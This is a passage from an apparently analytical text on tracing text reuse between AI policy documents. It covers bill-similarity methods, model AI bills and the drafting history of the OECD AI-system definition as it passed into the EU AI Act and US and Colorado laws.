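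Wilkerson and colleagues looked for shared policy ideas, which they defined as provisions that give someone substantive legal authority or impose a duty. Bills also share boilerplate, such as standard clauses that create commissions, require reports or adjust sums for inflation. To separate policy ideas from boilerplate, three people sorted 3,400 alignments (matched passages) into six categories. They agreed more than 90% of the time on whether an alignment contained a shared policy idea. Boilerplate was the largest category, and only about 16% of alignments clearly or probably contained a shared policy idea. Another 15% contained similar language but different ideas, such as education subsidies for nurses in one bill and for dentists in another.

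The researchers then trained a classifier to recognise boilerplate and looked for the alignment score that best separated shared ideas from the remaining matches. A cutoff of 1046 caught 97.3% of the shared ideas, but only 65% of the matches above it were genuine. Most of the false matches were boilerplate that the classifier had missed, so the researchers labelled more examples and retrained it. They also required each match to contain "shall", "may", "must" or "is amended", since nearly all the genuine ones did.

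With these filters, 312 of the health-care law's 432 substantive sections matched earlier bills. The paper reports 204 such bills in its results but 232 in its discussion. Only four of the 204 became law on their own. About a quarter of the bills had Republican sponsors, even though every Republican in Congress opposed the health-care law.

There is also evidence from outside the text for the break-time provision. Representative Carolyn Maloney, who had introduced an identical bill in the House, described the provision on her website as part of that bill. Such confirmation matters because text reuse cannot establish causality, as Wilkerson and colleagues acknowledge. The health-care law was also an unusually easy case because earlier health bills can't have copied from it. Its bill number had belonged to a proposal on mortgages for service members until the Senate replaced the entire text.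 Most laws appear in draft months before they pass, and other bills can borrow from those drafts.

### Checking the scores against other evidence

A threshold that works for one Congress may not work elsewhere. In *Text as Policy*, Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018) tested whether text reuse measures policy similarity, using 500,000 bills from US state legislatures. No one has a complete list of which state bills borrowed from which, so they checked the scores against three other sources.

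"Text as Policy: Measuring Policy Similarity through Bill Text Reuse" found more reuse between bills whose sponsors had similar ideologies, and a high degree of reuse among bills that the National Conference of State Legislatures had classified as covering the same policy. Rates of reuse between pairs of states also correlated with the ties in a network that shows how policies spread from state to state.

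The second test is the most direct, because people who were not looking for copied text judged which bills belonged together. Together the tests are good evidence that reuse reflects similar policy content, but as with the schools guidance, they do not show who copied whom. *Text as Policy* also reports that Republican legislators' bills resemble those of Republicans in other states more than Democrats' bills resemble one another. Republicans may copy one another more often, or they may use the same model legislation.

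### AI bills and their templates

The closest application to AI policy so far concerns model bills, which interest groups write for legislators to adapt. Like a declaration, a model bill has no legal force, but its writers phrase it as a statute so that legislators can copy it. Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025) searched 1,804 federal and state bills on AI and automated decisions for wording from three model bills. Their study, *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, by the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University, covered bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025.

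The researchers split every text into sentences, ignored those with fewer than ten words, and calculated partial ratios. They counted a bill as highly similar to a model if at least ten of the model's sentences reached 80% similarity with text in the bill.

| Model bill | Source | Similar bills, 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to mid-April) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online Civil Rights Act | Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, a US nonprofit | 4 | 3 | 5 |
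| Workday model bill | Reportedly Workday, a human-resources software company | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Model State Artificial Intelligence Act | American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative association | 0 | 2 | 2 |

At most 25 bills, or 1.4% of the collection, matched a model. This figure depends heavily on the threshold of ten matching sentences, which is easier to reach with a long model than a short one because a long model has more sentences that could match. Pham and colleagues chose ten after looking at the distribution of matches across all the bills, partly because they wanted the test to be strict enough for the Lawyers' Committee's longer text. They also shortened the 245 longest bills to the passages around AI-related keywords, keeping 23% of their words on average, so the search could not detect copying in the passages they removed.

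The news site The Record had already published a list of six state bills that resembled the Workday model. The ACLU and Brown researchers reproduced the list except for Connecticut's SB-2, which fell below their threshold, and added Oklahoma's HB 3835. Neither result for Connecticut is necessarily a mistake, because a reader may consider a few distinctive sentences enough evidence of borrowing, while the software requires ten.

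The dates leave the direction of influence unclear. Three of the bills that match the Workday model are from 2023, but The Record made the model public only in March 2024. Pham and colleagues say Workday might have shared the text privately with legislators, or some of the bills might have influenced the model. They do not discuss a similar question about the Lawyers' Committee's model. It came out in December 2023, so at least some of the four matching bills from that year were probably older.

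The strongest match in the study is between the Lawyers' Committee's model and the AI Civil Rights Act, a federal bill from September 2024. The sentences correspond almost one to one and in the same order, except that the bill omits the section on data security. A run of matches in the same order is much less likely to be a coincidence than ten similar sentences scattered through a long text. The Lawyers' Committee also endorsed the bill.

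### Why embedding similarity has no direction

Cosine similarity is the same whichever text comes first, so it can't show which text influenced the other. It also can't show whether there was any influence at all. The first version of *Influence of Normative Theories of Ethics* (Albayrakoğlu and Aydin, January 2026) nevertheless treated similarity as a proxy for influence. It compared the EU AI Act with encyclopedia entries on virtue ethics, which focuses on character; deontological ethics, which focuses on duties; and consequentialism, which focuses on outcomes. It concluded that deontological ethics had influenced the Act most.

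The revised version of October 2026 claims only an association. Deontological ethics again ranked first, this time with all eight language models and for both the recitals and the binding provisions. But any statute will resemble a text about duties and prohibitions, because it consists largely of them. Albayrakoğlu and Aydin raise this objection and recommend comparing the Act with other legislation to find out how much of the similarity comes from legal language alone. Until someone does this, we don't know whether the Act is closer to deontological ethics than other laws are.

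The scores are also hard to interpret on their own. Two of the eight models scored every pairing of a theory with part of the Act between 0.92 and 0.95, and any one of those scores seen alone would suggest a near-identical match. Another model scored the similarity between consequentialism and the Act's provisions at 0.02 in the January version and 0.32 in the October version. The revised study therefore compares only the rankings within each model.

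The dates of the texts can also be misleading. The theories are centuries older than the Act, but the encyclopedia entries used to represent them are editions from 2021 and 2023, when the Act was already in preparation. We know from history that the Act did not influence Kant, but a researcher comparing two AI policy documents from the same year has no such knowledge to rely on.

### What changes when the source is a declaration

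Researchers developed most of these methods for bills, which are long and use standardised language. AI declarations differ from bills in ways that make reuse harder to detect.

Passages reused from AI declarations are often too short to meet the usual thresholds. The twelve-word phrase about protecting unreleased model weights, which appears in both the White House commitments and the Seoul commitments, contains only three ten-word sequences, and Wilkerson and colleagues' filter requires five. If a law shared only this phrase with the commitments, the filter would discard the pair before scoring it. Even without the filter, the phrase's 95 characters would score 190 points. The cutoff is 1046, which takes at least 523 matching characters, or almost 90 words. A list of eight one-sentence promises also can't meet the ACLU and Brown threshold of ten matching sentences.

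DSSG describes how a higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more real ones. False matches are the bigger problem when comparing billions of pairs. A researcher comparing one short declaration with a few hundred laws can use a much lower threshold, because missed matches are the bigger problem at that scale and there are few enough comparisons to read the matches by hand.

Declarations are also abstract, so drafters often have to replace the original words when they turn a declaration into law. A legislator who wants to enforce "promptly disclose serious failures" has to decide how many hours "promptly" allows and which failures are serious. The resulting duty may share no words with the principle. Searching for reused text is therefore more likely to detect the influence of passages that legislators can copy whole, such as the OECD's definition of an AI system or a list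 of specific practices, and will tend to underestimate the influence of general principles.

If a principle's wording survives, it may do so only in the recitals. Albayrakoğlu and Aydin found that the AI Act's recitals were closer than its provisions to all three ethical theories, with every model they used. Like declarations, recitals state general purposes. A search that combines recitals and articles could therefore find extensive reuse even if nothing had been codified, so researchers should score the two separately.

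Translation removes shared wording. Pham and colleagues excluded Puerto Rico's legislature, which had introduced more than 20 bills related to AI, because the bills were in Spanish and their software worked only in English. Multilingual embedding models can compare an English declaration with a Spanish bill, but only by meaning, and similar meaning is weak evidence of borrowing. If the declaration has an official translation in the law's language, it is better to compare the law with that translation, because drafters who worked from it may have kept its wording.

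Stock phrases can make a later text appear to borrow from a declaration when it didn't. Declarations repeat expressions such as "human rights and fundamental freedoms", which diplomats used long before AI policy existed. Wilkerson and colleagues removed boilerplate with a classifier, but this is harder with declarations because their standard phrases often express their main principles.

### Dates, rare phrases, copied errors and baselines

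The most basic way to check whether a match is more than coincidence is to establish which text came first. Publication dates can mislead because a text may circulate privately before publication, as the Workday bills show. Successive versions of a bill are more informative. If a phrase is missing from the bill as introduced but appears in an amendment soon after a declaration, the declaration is a more plausible source than if the phrase was there from the start. Wilkerson and colleagues recommend studying these changes for the same reason.

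Rare phrases, like rare principles, should count for more than common ones. A standard weight is the logarithm of N/n, where N is the number of documents in a reference collection and n is the number that contain the phrase. Suppose 400 of 1,000 older policy documents contain "human rights and fundamental freedoms" and only one contains "promptly and candidly disclose". Using base-10 logarithms, the weights are about 0.4 and 3, so a match on the second phrase counts more than seven times as much.

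The reference collection should contain only documents older than the declaration. Otherwise, phrases that many governments copied from the declaration would look common. Wilkerson and colleagues excluded some ten-word sequences that occurred more than 100 times. That rule makes sense for boilerplate in Congress, but with declarations it might remove the most widely copied wording from the search.

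Shared errors are particularly strong evidence of copying, since two drafters are unlikely to make the same odd mistake independently. A misspelling that appears in both texts, or a reference in both to an annex that neither has, would suggest that one text came from the other or that both came from the same flawed source. DSSG's tool matched a 2015 Wisconsin abortion bill with a 2012 Louisiana bill, and the two differed mostly in formatting and misspellings such as "neurodeveolopmental". The matching text is evidence of copying, but those misspellings are not, because the bills don't share them.

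Shared errors are evidence of copying, but they will be rare because officials usually proofread declarations carefully. The order of a list can also be evidence. Eight items can appear in 40,320 different orders, and the Seoul commitments list the eight White House promises in their original order. Some orders are more natural than others, so the odds of a coincidence are higher than one in 40,320, but still very low.

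The remaining check is to compare the law's score with a baseline of unrelated documents. The researcher scores the declaration against laws that can't have drawn on it, such as technology laws passed before it existed, and counts how many score at least as high as the law in question. If 12 of 200 older laws do, a match that strong occurs about 6% of the time without any borrowing. The baseline should also consist of laws, because almost any law would appear to borrow from the declaration if the baseline were newspaper articles.

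A baseline can rule out coincidence but not a common source, so the researcher also has to compare the law with earlier texts that the declaration drew on. Small differences in wording between these texts can help identify the source. For example, a law that mentions "the world's greatest challenges" is closer to the Seoul commitments than to the White House version, but the phrase is so common that the law's drafters might not have read either text.

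## The OECD definition of an AI system in later laws

Legislators can copy a definition whole, so the OECD's definition of an AI system is a good test of how far wording from a nonbinding text can spread. Governments adopted it in May 2019 as part of the OECD Recommendation on AI. Versions of it now appear in US federal law, the EU AI Act and an international treaty. Dated drafts of several of these texts survive, so researchers can often work out who took which words from whom.

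### A textbook and a scoping paper

Part of the definition predates the OECD's principles. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents for definitions of the two terms. They trace most regulators' and standards bodies' definitions to two sources. One is Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which describes an "agent" that perceives and acts on its environment. The other is a 2019 scoping paper by the OECD's expert group on AI, which adapted the textbook's scheme and added expressions such as "machine-based system".

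Some of these links are supported by a citation, such as NIST's note that it adapted its definition from the OECD Recommendation and an ISO standard. For others, Sun and colleagues rely more on similar wording. The textbook may be a common source of that wording, though this is much less likely when whole clauses match.

The table sets out the key phrases of the OECD's two versions and of the laws and treaty that followed.

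| Date | Text | Kind of system | Objectives | Outputs | Affected environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | OECD Recommendation | "machine-based system" | "human-defined" | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "real or virtual" |
| January 2021 | US National AI Initiative Act of 2020 | "machine-based system" | "human-defined" | The same three | "real or virtual" |
| November 2023 | OECD revision | "machine-based system" | "explicit or implicit" | The same three and "content" | "physical or virtual" |
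| May 2024 | Council of Europe convention on AI | "machine-based system" | "explicit or implicit" | The same four | "physical or virtual" |
| May 2024 | Colorado's SB 24-205 | "any machine-based system" | "any explicit or implicit objective" | The same four, reordered | "physical or virtual" |
| 2024 | EU AI Act, Article 3(1) | "machine-based system" | "explicit or implicit" | The same four | "physical or virtual" |
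| May 2026 | Colorado's SB 26-189 | "technology that processes personal data" | Not mentioned | "predictions, recommendations, classifications, rankings, scores" and other information | Not mentioned |

### The US copy of the 2019 version

Congress was the first legislature in the table to use the definition. The National AI Initiative Act, which coordinates federal agencies' work on AI, reproduces the OECD's main sentence word for word. Congress left out the second sentence, on autonomy, and added that AI systems perceive environments, "abstract such perceptions into models" and use those models to formulate options. These additions also came from the OECD, since they closely follow the expert group's scoping paper.

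Congress made one change that could affect the law's scope. The scoping paper's definition covered systems whose models were built "manually or automatically", while the US act mentions only analysis "in an automated manner". A literal reading of the act would exclude expert systems whose rules people wrote by hand, although such systems were a major form of AI in the 1980s.

The US definition did not change when the OECD's did. President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 adopted the definition in the 2020 act, and the OECD replaced its definition nine days later. Nathan Walker, who wrote the entry on the act in Cavello, Garcia and Tursman's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026), a handbook from the policy organisation Aspen Digital, wants Congress to update it. Walker thinks the act probably covers systems that generate text and images, but says it does not address autonomy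 or systems that change after deployment. Texas avoided tying its NIST clause to an outdated text by referring to the "most recent version".

### The EU text from 2021 to 2024

The EU's definition went through more versions. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. It kept the OECD's "human-defined objectives" and three kinds of output, but replaced "machine-based system" with "software" and required that developers had used at least one technique from an annex. The annex had three parts:

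- machine learning;
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems;
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (updating probabilities as data arrive), and search and optimisation methods.

Trincado Castán, in *The legal concept of artificial intelligence* (2024), reports that some commenters on the proposal accepted the definition as it was, while many criticised it. Nearly all software uses something from the list's third group, so critics warned that the Act might cover almost any program, even though the list appeared to narrow the OECD's definition. Others objected that a closed list would miss techniques not yet invented, and that developers could escape the law by choosing an unlisted method.

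The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, deleted the annex in November 2022. Its version of the definition named only machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and required a system to infer how to achieve its objectives. This narrowed the law less than the shorter list suggests, because the Council moved most of the annex's third group into recitals that explained the other two. The Council also amended an existing recital to exclude systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people.

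The European Parliament returned to a definition that closely followed the OECD's. The law firm Akin Gump reports that EU negotiators agreed on the wording on March 7, 2023, and Parliament adopted it in June. The definition named no techniques, which made it easier to apply to future technology but left little except "varying levels of autonomy" to separate AI from ordinary software. Parliament listed learning, reasoning and modelling as AI's key characteristics in a recital, but included none of them in the definition.

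The final text of the EU AI Act's *Article 3* also has no list of techniques, but it requires a system to infer how to generate its outputs, so the Act's scope depends heavily on what "infer" means. In the OECD's *What is AI?* (2024), inferring includes deriving a model from data while building the system, and systems that reason from hand-written knowledge count as AI. Margaret Mitchell, writing in the Aspen handbook about the same wording, doubts that rule-based programs such as the early chatbot ELIZA infer anything, and thinks the wording covers traditional weather forecasting software, which few people would call AI. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the question are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the last word, as the data-protection confederation CEDPO explains in *How to define an AI System under the AI Act*.

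The Act also imposes separate duties on providers of AI models and providers of AI systems, but the OECD texts do not settle the boundary between the two. Sun and colleagues found that the OECD described a model as a representation of a system's environment in 2022, and in 2024 mainly as the component that produces outputs from inputs. The OECD has explained that it deliberately left liability out of its definition. Vague wording did little harm in a recommendation, but in a law it can affect which company has to comply with a rule.

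### Borrowing in both directions

Although the history so far suggests that the EU adapted the OECD's wording, much of the wording in the OECD's revised definition had already appeared in EU drafts. The OECD adopted that revision on November 8, 2023, during the EU's negotiations. The next table shows which OECD or EU text first used each main phrase of the final Act.

| Phrase in the final AI Act | First appearance |
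|---|---|
| "machine-based system" | OECD, 2019 |
| "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | OECD, 2019 |
| "content" as an output | Commission, April 2021 |
| "infers" | Council, November 2022 |
| "explicit or implicit objectives" | EU negotiators, March 2023 |
| "physical or virtual environments" | EU negotiators, March 2023 |
| "from the input it receives" | OECD, November 2023 |
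| "adaptiveness after deployment" | OECD, November 2023 |

EU negotiators agreed on the words "explicit or implicit objectives" eight months before the OECD adopted them, so comparing only the OECD text of November 2023 with the AI Act of 2024 would wrongly suggest that the EU had copied them. The EU probably did take the last two phrases from the OECD. The law firm Morgan Lewis reported in *EU AI Act* (2023) that the EU institutions had not agreed on a definition as of September 26. They reached a provisional deal on the Act in December, a month after the OECD's revision, and the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* describes the result as "aligned with the revised definition". The order of the outputs is further evidence, since the Commission and the Council had put "content" first, but the final Act puts it second, as the OECD did.

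The AI Act's definition combines wording from the OECD's 2019 definition and its later revision. The 2019 version described AI systems as "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", and Parliament copied this phrase in 2023. The OECD then removed it because readers might think that a single system's autonomy changes over time, but the Act kept it.

According to the OECD, it dropped "human-defined" because large language models acquire some of their objectives in training, and it added "content" to make clear that the definition covers generative AI. It also said it wanted to align its definition with work under way in the EU and Japan. The EU drafts therefore probably influenced the OECD text, but ChatGPT's release in November 2022 may have led both the EU and the OECD to pay more attention to generated content.

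The OECD approved the new definition in 2023 and other amendments to the Recommendation in 2024, as the Council of Europe's *AI Systems* points out. Some sources, including the Aspen handbook's timeline, incorrectly date the new definition to 2024. That would place it after the EU's December 2023 agreement, and "adaptiveness after deployment" would appear to have gone from the EU to the OECD.

### Copies of the revised version

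The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted its convention on AI on May 17, 2024. Its definition of an AI system differs from the OECD's by a single word, using "may influence" instead of "can influence", which seems unlikely to affect the treaty's scope. According to the commentary *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan and others had signed the convention, but no state had ratified it when the commentary appeared. The definition therefore did not yet bind anyone as treaty law.

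Colorado's governor signed SB 24-205 on the same day. Legislators had changed "a machine-based system" to "any machine-based system" and dropped the sentence on autonomy and adaptiveness, so the definition was at least as broad as the OECD's. But the law's main duties applied only to "high-risk" systems used for important decisions, and it exempted tools such as calculators and spell-checkers unless they made such decisions. The breadth of a definition is therefore a poor guide to how many companies a law affects. The OECD had noted that regulators might need extra criteria to narrow its definition.

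When Colorado replaced the act in May 2026, it dropped the OECD's wording. The new law covers "automated decision-making technology". Baker Botts's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces AI Act* describes this as technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce output for decisions about an individual. A program no longer has to infer anything to be covered, but it must process personal data. The law also excludes databases, firewalls and some spreadsheets.

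### Overlap scores

Jaccard similarity and the longest run of identical words make these comparisons more precise. Here, Jaccard similarity compares the distinct words in each definition instead of cited sources. The final AI Act uses 44 different words to define an AI system and the OECD's 2023 version uses 43. Of the 50 different words across the two definitions, 37 appear in both, so the score is 0.74. Both measures ignore punctuation and the opening words that name the term, treat hyphenated compounds as one word, and count "output" and "outputs" as different words.

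| Earlier text | Later text | Jaccard similarity | Longest shared run (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US defence act, 2018 | OECD, 2019 | 0.11 | 2 |
| OECD, 2019 | US act of 2020 | 0.40 | 22 |
| OECD, 2019 | Commission proposal, 2021 | 0.32 | 8 |
| OECD, 2019 | Parliament text, 2023 | 0.56 | 8 |
| OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | 0.35 | 4 |
| Parliament text, 2023 | OECD, 2023 | 0.48 | 5 |
| OECD, 2019 | EU AI Act, 2024 | 0.40 | 8 |
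| OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act, 2024 | 0.74 | 30 |
| OECD, 2023 | Colorado, 2024 | 0.51 | 7 |
| OECD, 2023 | Colorado, 2026 | 0.12 | 2 |

The first row is a baseline. Congress defined AI for the Defense Department in 2018, before the OECD had published a definition, but the two definitions score 0.11 because they share words such as "system", "that" and "or". Colorado's 2026 definition scores about the same against the OECD's, so its wording provides no evidence of borrowing.

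The definitions in the US act and the EU AI Act both have a Jaccard similarity of 0.40 to the 2019 OECD definition, although Congress copied a 22-word sentence and the EU kept no more than eight consecutive words. The US additions on perception and models enlarge that definition's vocabulary, which lowers its score. Jaccard similarity alone would therefore not identify the US act as the clearest case of copying in the table.

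The scores also support the view that the OECD and the EU borrowed from each other. By this measure, the OECD's revised definition is closer to Parliament's draft (0.48) than to the OECD's own earlier definition (0.35). The difference is modest, and part of the similarity exists because Parliament had already borrowed from the OECD, but the OECD is unlikely to have revised its definition without considering the EU's.

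The measures cannot identify the source of the definition in Colorado's 2024 act. It scores 0.51 against the OECD's 2023 version and 0.50 against the EU AI Act. In the Aspen handbook, Eleanor Tursman's timeline connects the act to the OECD's update, while Rumman Chowdhury's entry describes it as a descendant of the EU's draft and NIST's framework. The OECD and EU texts were both public when legislators introduced the bill in April 2024, and a drafter could have found the same 30 words in either. Identifying the source would take the drafters' notes or testimony.

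### Four families of legal definitions

The OECD's definition has competitors. Cavello and colleagues sort legal definitions of AI into four families, which they call lineages, and find that existing and proposed laws almost always use a variant of one of them:

- the 2018 US defence definition, which federal laws often adopt by reference;
- the OECD definition;
- the "automated decision system" of the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a US bill from 2019 that focuses on a system's effect on decisions and not on how it works;
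- "general-purpose AI" from the EU AI Act, which covers models with many uses.

The families often mix, so a law placed in one may also have borrowed from others. The handbook puts California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, in the general-purpose family.

The handbook came out in March 2026, two months before Colorado's new law, so it does not classify the new definition. The definition's wording suggests a move from the OECD family to the third one. The 2022 version of the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill Congress has never passed, covers any system that "uses computation" to produce a result on which someone bases "a decision or judgment", and Colorado's 2026 definition includes the same elements. Colorado seems to have replaced one model without legal force with another, although its drafters may have taken the idea from somewhere else, such as California's privacy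 rules.

### What the definition's spread means for other principles

The case is strong evidence that nonbinding wording can enter binding law, and fairly good evidence that it can change what the law covers. In March 2022, a draft opinion from Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee proposed limiting the Act to machine learning and optimisation, which would have left out expert systems. Parliament chose OECD-style wording instead, and explained in a recital that it wanted to align with international organisations to ensure "legal certainty, harmonisation and wide acceptance". Without the OECD text, the Act might have kept a list of techniques, or it might have ended up just as broad, since several groups had urged the EU to cover all software used for automated decisions.

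The spread of the OECD's definition does not show that its other content spreads as easily. A definition establishes what a law is about but requires nothing of anyone until legislators attach a duty to it. Every AI law needs a description of its subject, and copying an accepted one saves drafters work. The Aspen handbook, drawing on interviews with legislative staff, reports that drafters often reuse whole definitions, even in laws with very different goals. Companies that sell in several countries also benefit from a shared definition. BSA, a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, recommended the OECD's definition in 2023 comments on a bill. Few of these advantages apply to a fairness rule, which costs companies money and requires legislators to agree on what counts as unfair.

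US executive orders show that adopting a definition commits a government to little. Walker counts six orders from 2023 to 2025, some by President Biden and some by President Trump, that use the 2020 act's definition. Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI safety after returning to office but continued to use the same definition. If the OECD's principles had spread with its definition, we would expect the two presidents' policies to be much more alike.

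Colorado is harder to interpret. Its 2024 act combined an OECD-style definition with a duty to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, and its 2026 replacement has neither. CFO Dive reports that the new law removes every reference to algorithmic discrimination, and that xAI, which had sued to block the old one, objected particularly to that duty as unconstitutionally vague. Industry groups had also complained about the old act's breadth, so legislators had separate reasons to change each part, and dropping both may not mean that the definition and the fairness principle depend on each other.

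A better test would start from the fairness principle. Researchers could collect AI laws passed since 2019, record which use the OECD's definition and which prohibit discrimination by AI systems, and check whether the two occur together more often than chance would predict. They would also have to account for older anti-discrimination law, which could lead a country to adopt a fairness rule even if its legislators had never read the OECD's principles.

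## Drafting histories: the EU ethics guidelines and the AI Act

Unlike the OECD's definition, which only described what a law covers, the EU's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI set out requirements that cost companies money to meet. An expert group published the Guidelines in 2019, and five years later the EU adopted the AI Act, a binding law on many of the same subjects. To find out whether the Guidelines shaped the Act, researchers can use process tracing, which tests a causal claim about one case against drafts, dates, minutes and interviews.

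Before reading the records, the researcher writes down what they should contain if the declaration mattered and what they should contain if it did not. Someone who reads the records first can usually find an explanation that fits them.

### Necessary and sufficient evidence

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera sorted evidence by whether it is necessary and whether it is sufficient to establish a claim. Evidence is necessary if the claim can't be true without it, and sufficient if it could exist only if the claim were true. The table gives an invented example of each of the four combinations for the claim that the Guidelines led the European Commission to propose a duty of human oversight.

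| Test | Necessary? | Sufficient? | Example | What the result means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | No | No | A politician praises the Guidelines in a speech about the law | Finding it helps the claim slightly, and its absence hurts slightly |
| Hoop | Yes | No | The drafters had the Guidelines before they chose the duty | Its absence refutes the claim, but finding it proves little |
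| Smoking gun | No | Yes | A dated memo proposes the duty because the Guidelines exposed a gap | Finding it confirms the claim, but its absence proves little |
| Doubly decisive | Yes | Yes | A complete set of drafts and minutes identifies who added the duty and why | The result settles the question either way |

Real evidence is rarely necessary or sufficient in the strict sense. An official might write the memo to please a superior, for example. The Bayesian version of process tracing therefore replaces yes and no with probabilities. If H is the claim and E the evidence, then

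P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / [P(E | H) P(H) + P(E | not H) P(not H)]

The numbers in this example are invented. Before looking at the records, a researcher gives a probability of 0.30 to the claim that the Guidelines shaped the duty. The researcher then looks for a Commission document that names the Guidelines as the duty's source. The researcher expects to find one with probability 0.9 if the Guidelines mattered and 0.2 if they did not, since officials sometimes credit a text out of courtesy. Finding one would raise the probability of the claim to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or about 0.66. Finding none would lower it to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.56), or about 0.05.

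Suppose the researcher finds three such documents. If they are independent, the probability rises to about 0.98. But if the same office wrote all three and repeated the same account, as is common in official records, the second and third add almost nothing, and the probability should stay near 0.66.

### What the records should contain

The claim to test is that the Guidelines changed which duties the AI Act places on high-risk systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. If it is true, the drafters must have known the Guidelines before they chose the duties. We would also expect at least one duty on a subject that earlier law neglected and the Guidelines emphasised, and working documents that describe how the drafters got from one text to the other. If the claim is false, the duties should follow older law, and the Guidelines should appear only in preambles and lists of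 background documents.

### From the expert group to the 2021 proposal

The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018 to write ethics guidelines and recommend policies and investments. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group, describes its work in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The group released a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and presented the final text on April 8, 2019. The Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises the final text's seven requirements: human oversight and informed decisions about AI systems, safety and reliability, privacy and proper data handling, transparency, fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability.

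The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) welcomed all seven of the Guidelines' requirements on the day the Guidelines were published, so they easily pass the hoop test. This proves little, because the Commission had ordered the Guidelines itself. Smuha's account appeared in August 2019, before the Commission had proposed any AI law, so it can't have been written with hindsight. Its subtitle describes the Guidelines as part of a "continuous journey" towards a governance framework, which suggests that people close to the expert group already expected more to follow. However, the account is too early to cover what the drafters of the Act did.

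The Guidelines included a checklist for companies, which more than 350 organisations tested in the second half of 2019. The main result, which the European Commission reported in its White Paper of February 2020, was that existing law already reflected several of the requirements but in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight. The White Paper proposed duties for high-risk systems on training data, record-keeping, information for users, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight, with extra rules for uses such as remote face recognition. These duties address all three gaps, and the Commission wrote that it had taken the Guidelines into account when drawing them up.

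This is the best evidence that the Guidelines changed the content of the law, because it links a test of their checklist to a gap in the law, and that gap to a proposal to fill it. It would count as smoking-gun evidence if someone other than the Commission had recorded it.

The Commission gave the same account in 2021. Its *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied the proposal for the AI Act, traced the preparatory work back to the group of 52 experts. The proposal's explanatory memorandum, available as EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021), describes the requirements for high-risk systems as "derived from the Ethics Guidelines". But the Commission had appointed the experts and had reason to show that outsiders had helped shape its bill, so the White Paper, the impact assessment and the memorandum are closer to one piece of evidence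 than to three.

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, rejected the first draft of the AI Act's assessment in December 2020. Its second opinion, *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for artificial intelligence*, was positive and noted that the draft under review might differ from the final version. Comparing the rejected draft with the published version would show whether officials credited the Guidelines from the start or added them during revision.

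The wording also suggests that the Act borrowed from the Guidelines. The Guidelines' checklist included a question on whether companies had a "stop button or procedure" to abort an operation safely. The White Paper used the same phrase about driverless cars, and Article 14 of the Act mentions a "'stop' button or a similar procedure". EU machinery law required emergency stops long before the Guidelines, so the idea alone would be weak evidence. But all three texts add a procedure as an alternative to the button, which is harder to explain without borrowing. The drafters of Article 14 otherwise wrote their own text, which does not use the Guidelines' names for different kinds of oversight, such as "human-in-the-loop".

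### Article 4a and recital 27

The Commission's proposal imposed most of its duties on high-risk systems and left nearly all other systems to voluntary codes of conduct. Parliament wanted principles that applied to every system. In an earlier report, the European Parliament (2020) had listed the Guidelines among its background documents and asked the Commission to turn ethical principles into legislation. In June 2023, it voted to add an Article 4a to the AI Act, which would have required companies to make their "best efforts" to follow six general principles. These had the same names as six of the Guidelines' seven requirements, except that "societal" had become "social". The requirement left out was accountability.

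Article 4a would have changed less than its position in the Act suggests. Companies with high-risk systems would have satisfied it by meeting the Act's other requirements. Companies with other systems could have applied its principles through standards and codes of conduct, "without creating new obligations". Its main legal effect would probably have been on how courts and standards bodies interpreted the rest of the Act.

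The negotiators removed Article 4a, and most of its content ended up in recital 27 of the final Act. The recital lists the Guidelines' seven requirements, which it describes as non-binding principles, but explains only six, leaving out accountability. It also uses "societal" in the list and "social" in the explanations. These mismatches are evidence of borrowing, since the drafters probably took the list from the Guidelines and the explanations from Article 4a without making the two consistent.

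According to the recital, the principles should serve as a basis for codes of conduct. Article 95 of the Act also lists the EU's ethical guidelines among the subjects that such codes can cover. The article legally requires officials to help companies draw up the codes, but no company has to sign one.

The records of these negotiations are less complete than those of the Commission's preparation. Some national governments' positions are on file, such as Italy's written comments of November 2021 on the first 29 articles, but the Council circulated them as restricted working papers. Without minutes from the final negotiations, we don't know who asked for Article 4a to be removed or what they received in return.

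### What became of the seven requirements

| Requirement, 2019 | White Paper, 2020 | Proposal, 2021 | In Article 4a, 2023? | Duty for high-risk systems, 2024 | Left to recital 27 or voluntary codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Human oversight | Article 14 | Yes | Article 14 (oversight) and Article 27 (fundamental-rights assessment by some users) | Respect for personal autonomy in general |
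| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness and accuracy | Articles 9 and 15 | Yes | Articles 9 and 15 | Little |
| Privacy and data governance | Training data | Article 10 | Yes | Article 10 (data quality) | Privacy, which data-protection law makes binding |
| Transparency | Information and record-keeping | Articles 11 to 13 | Yes | Articles 11 to 13 | Explainability as a general aim |
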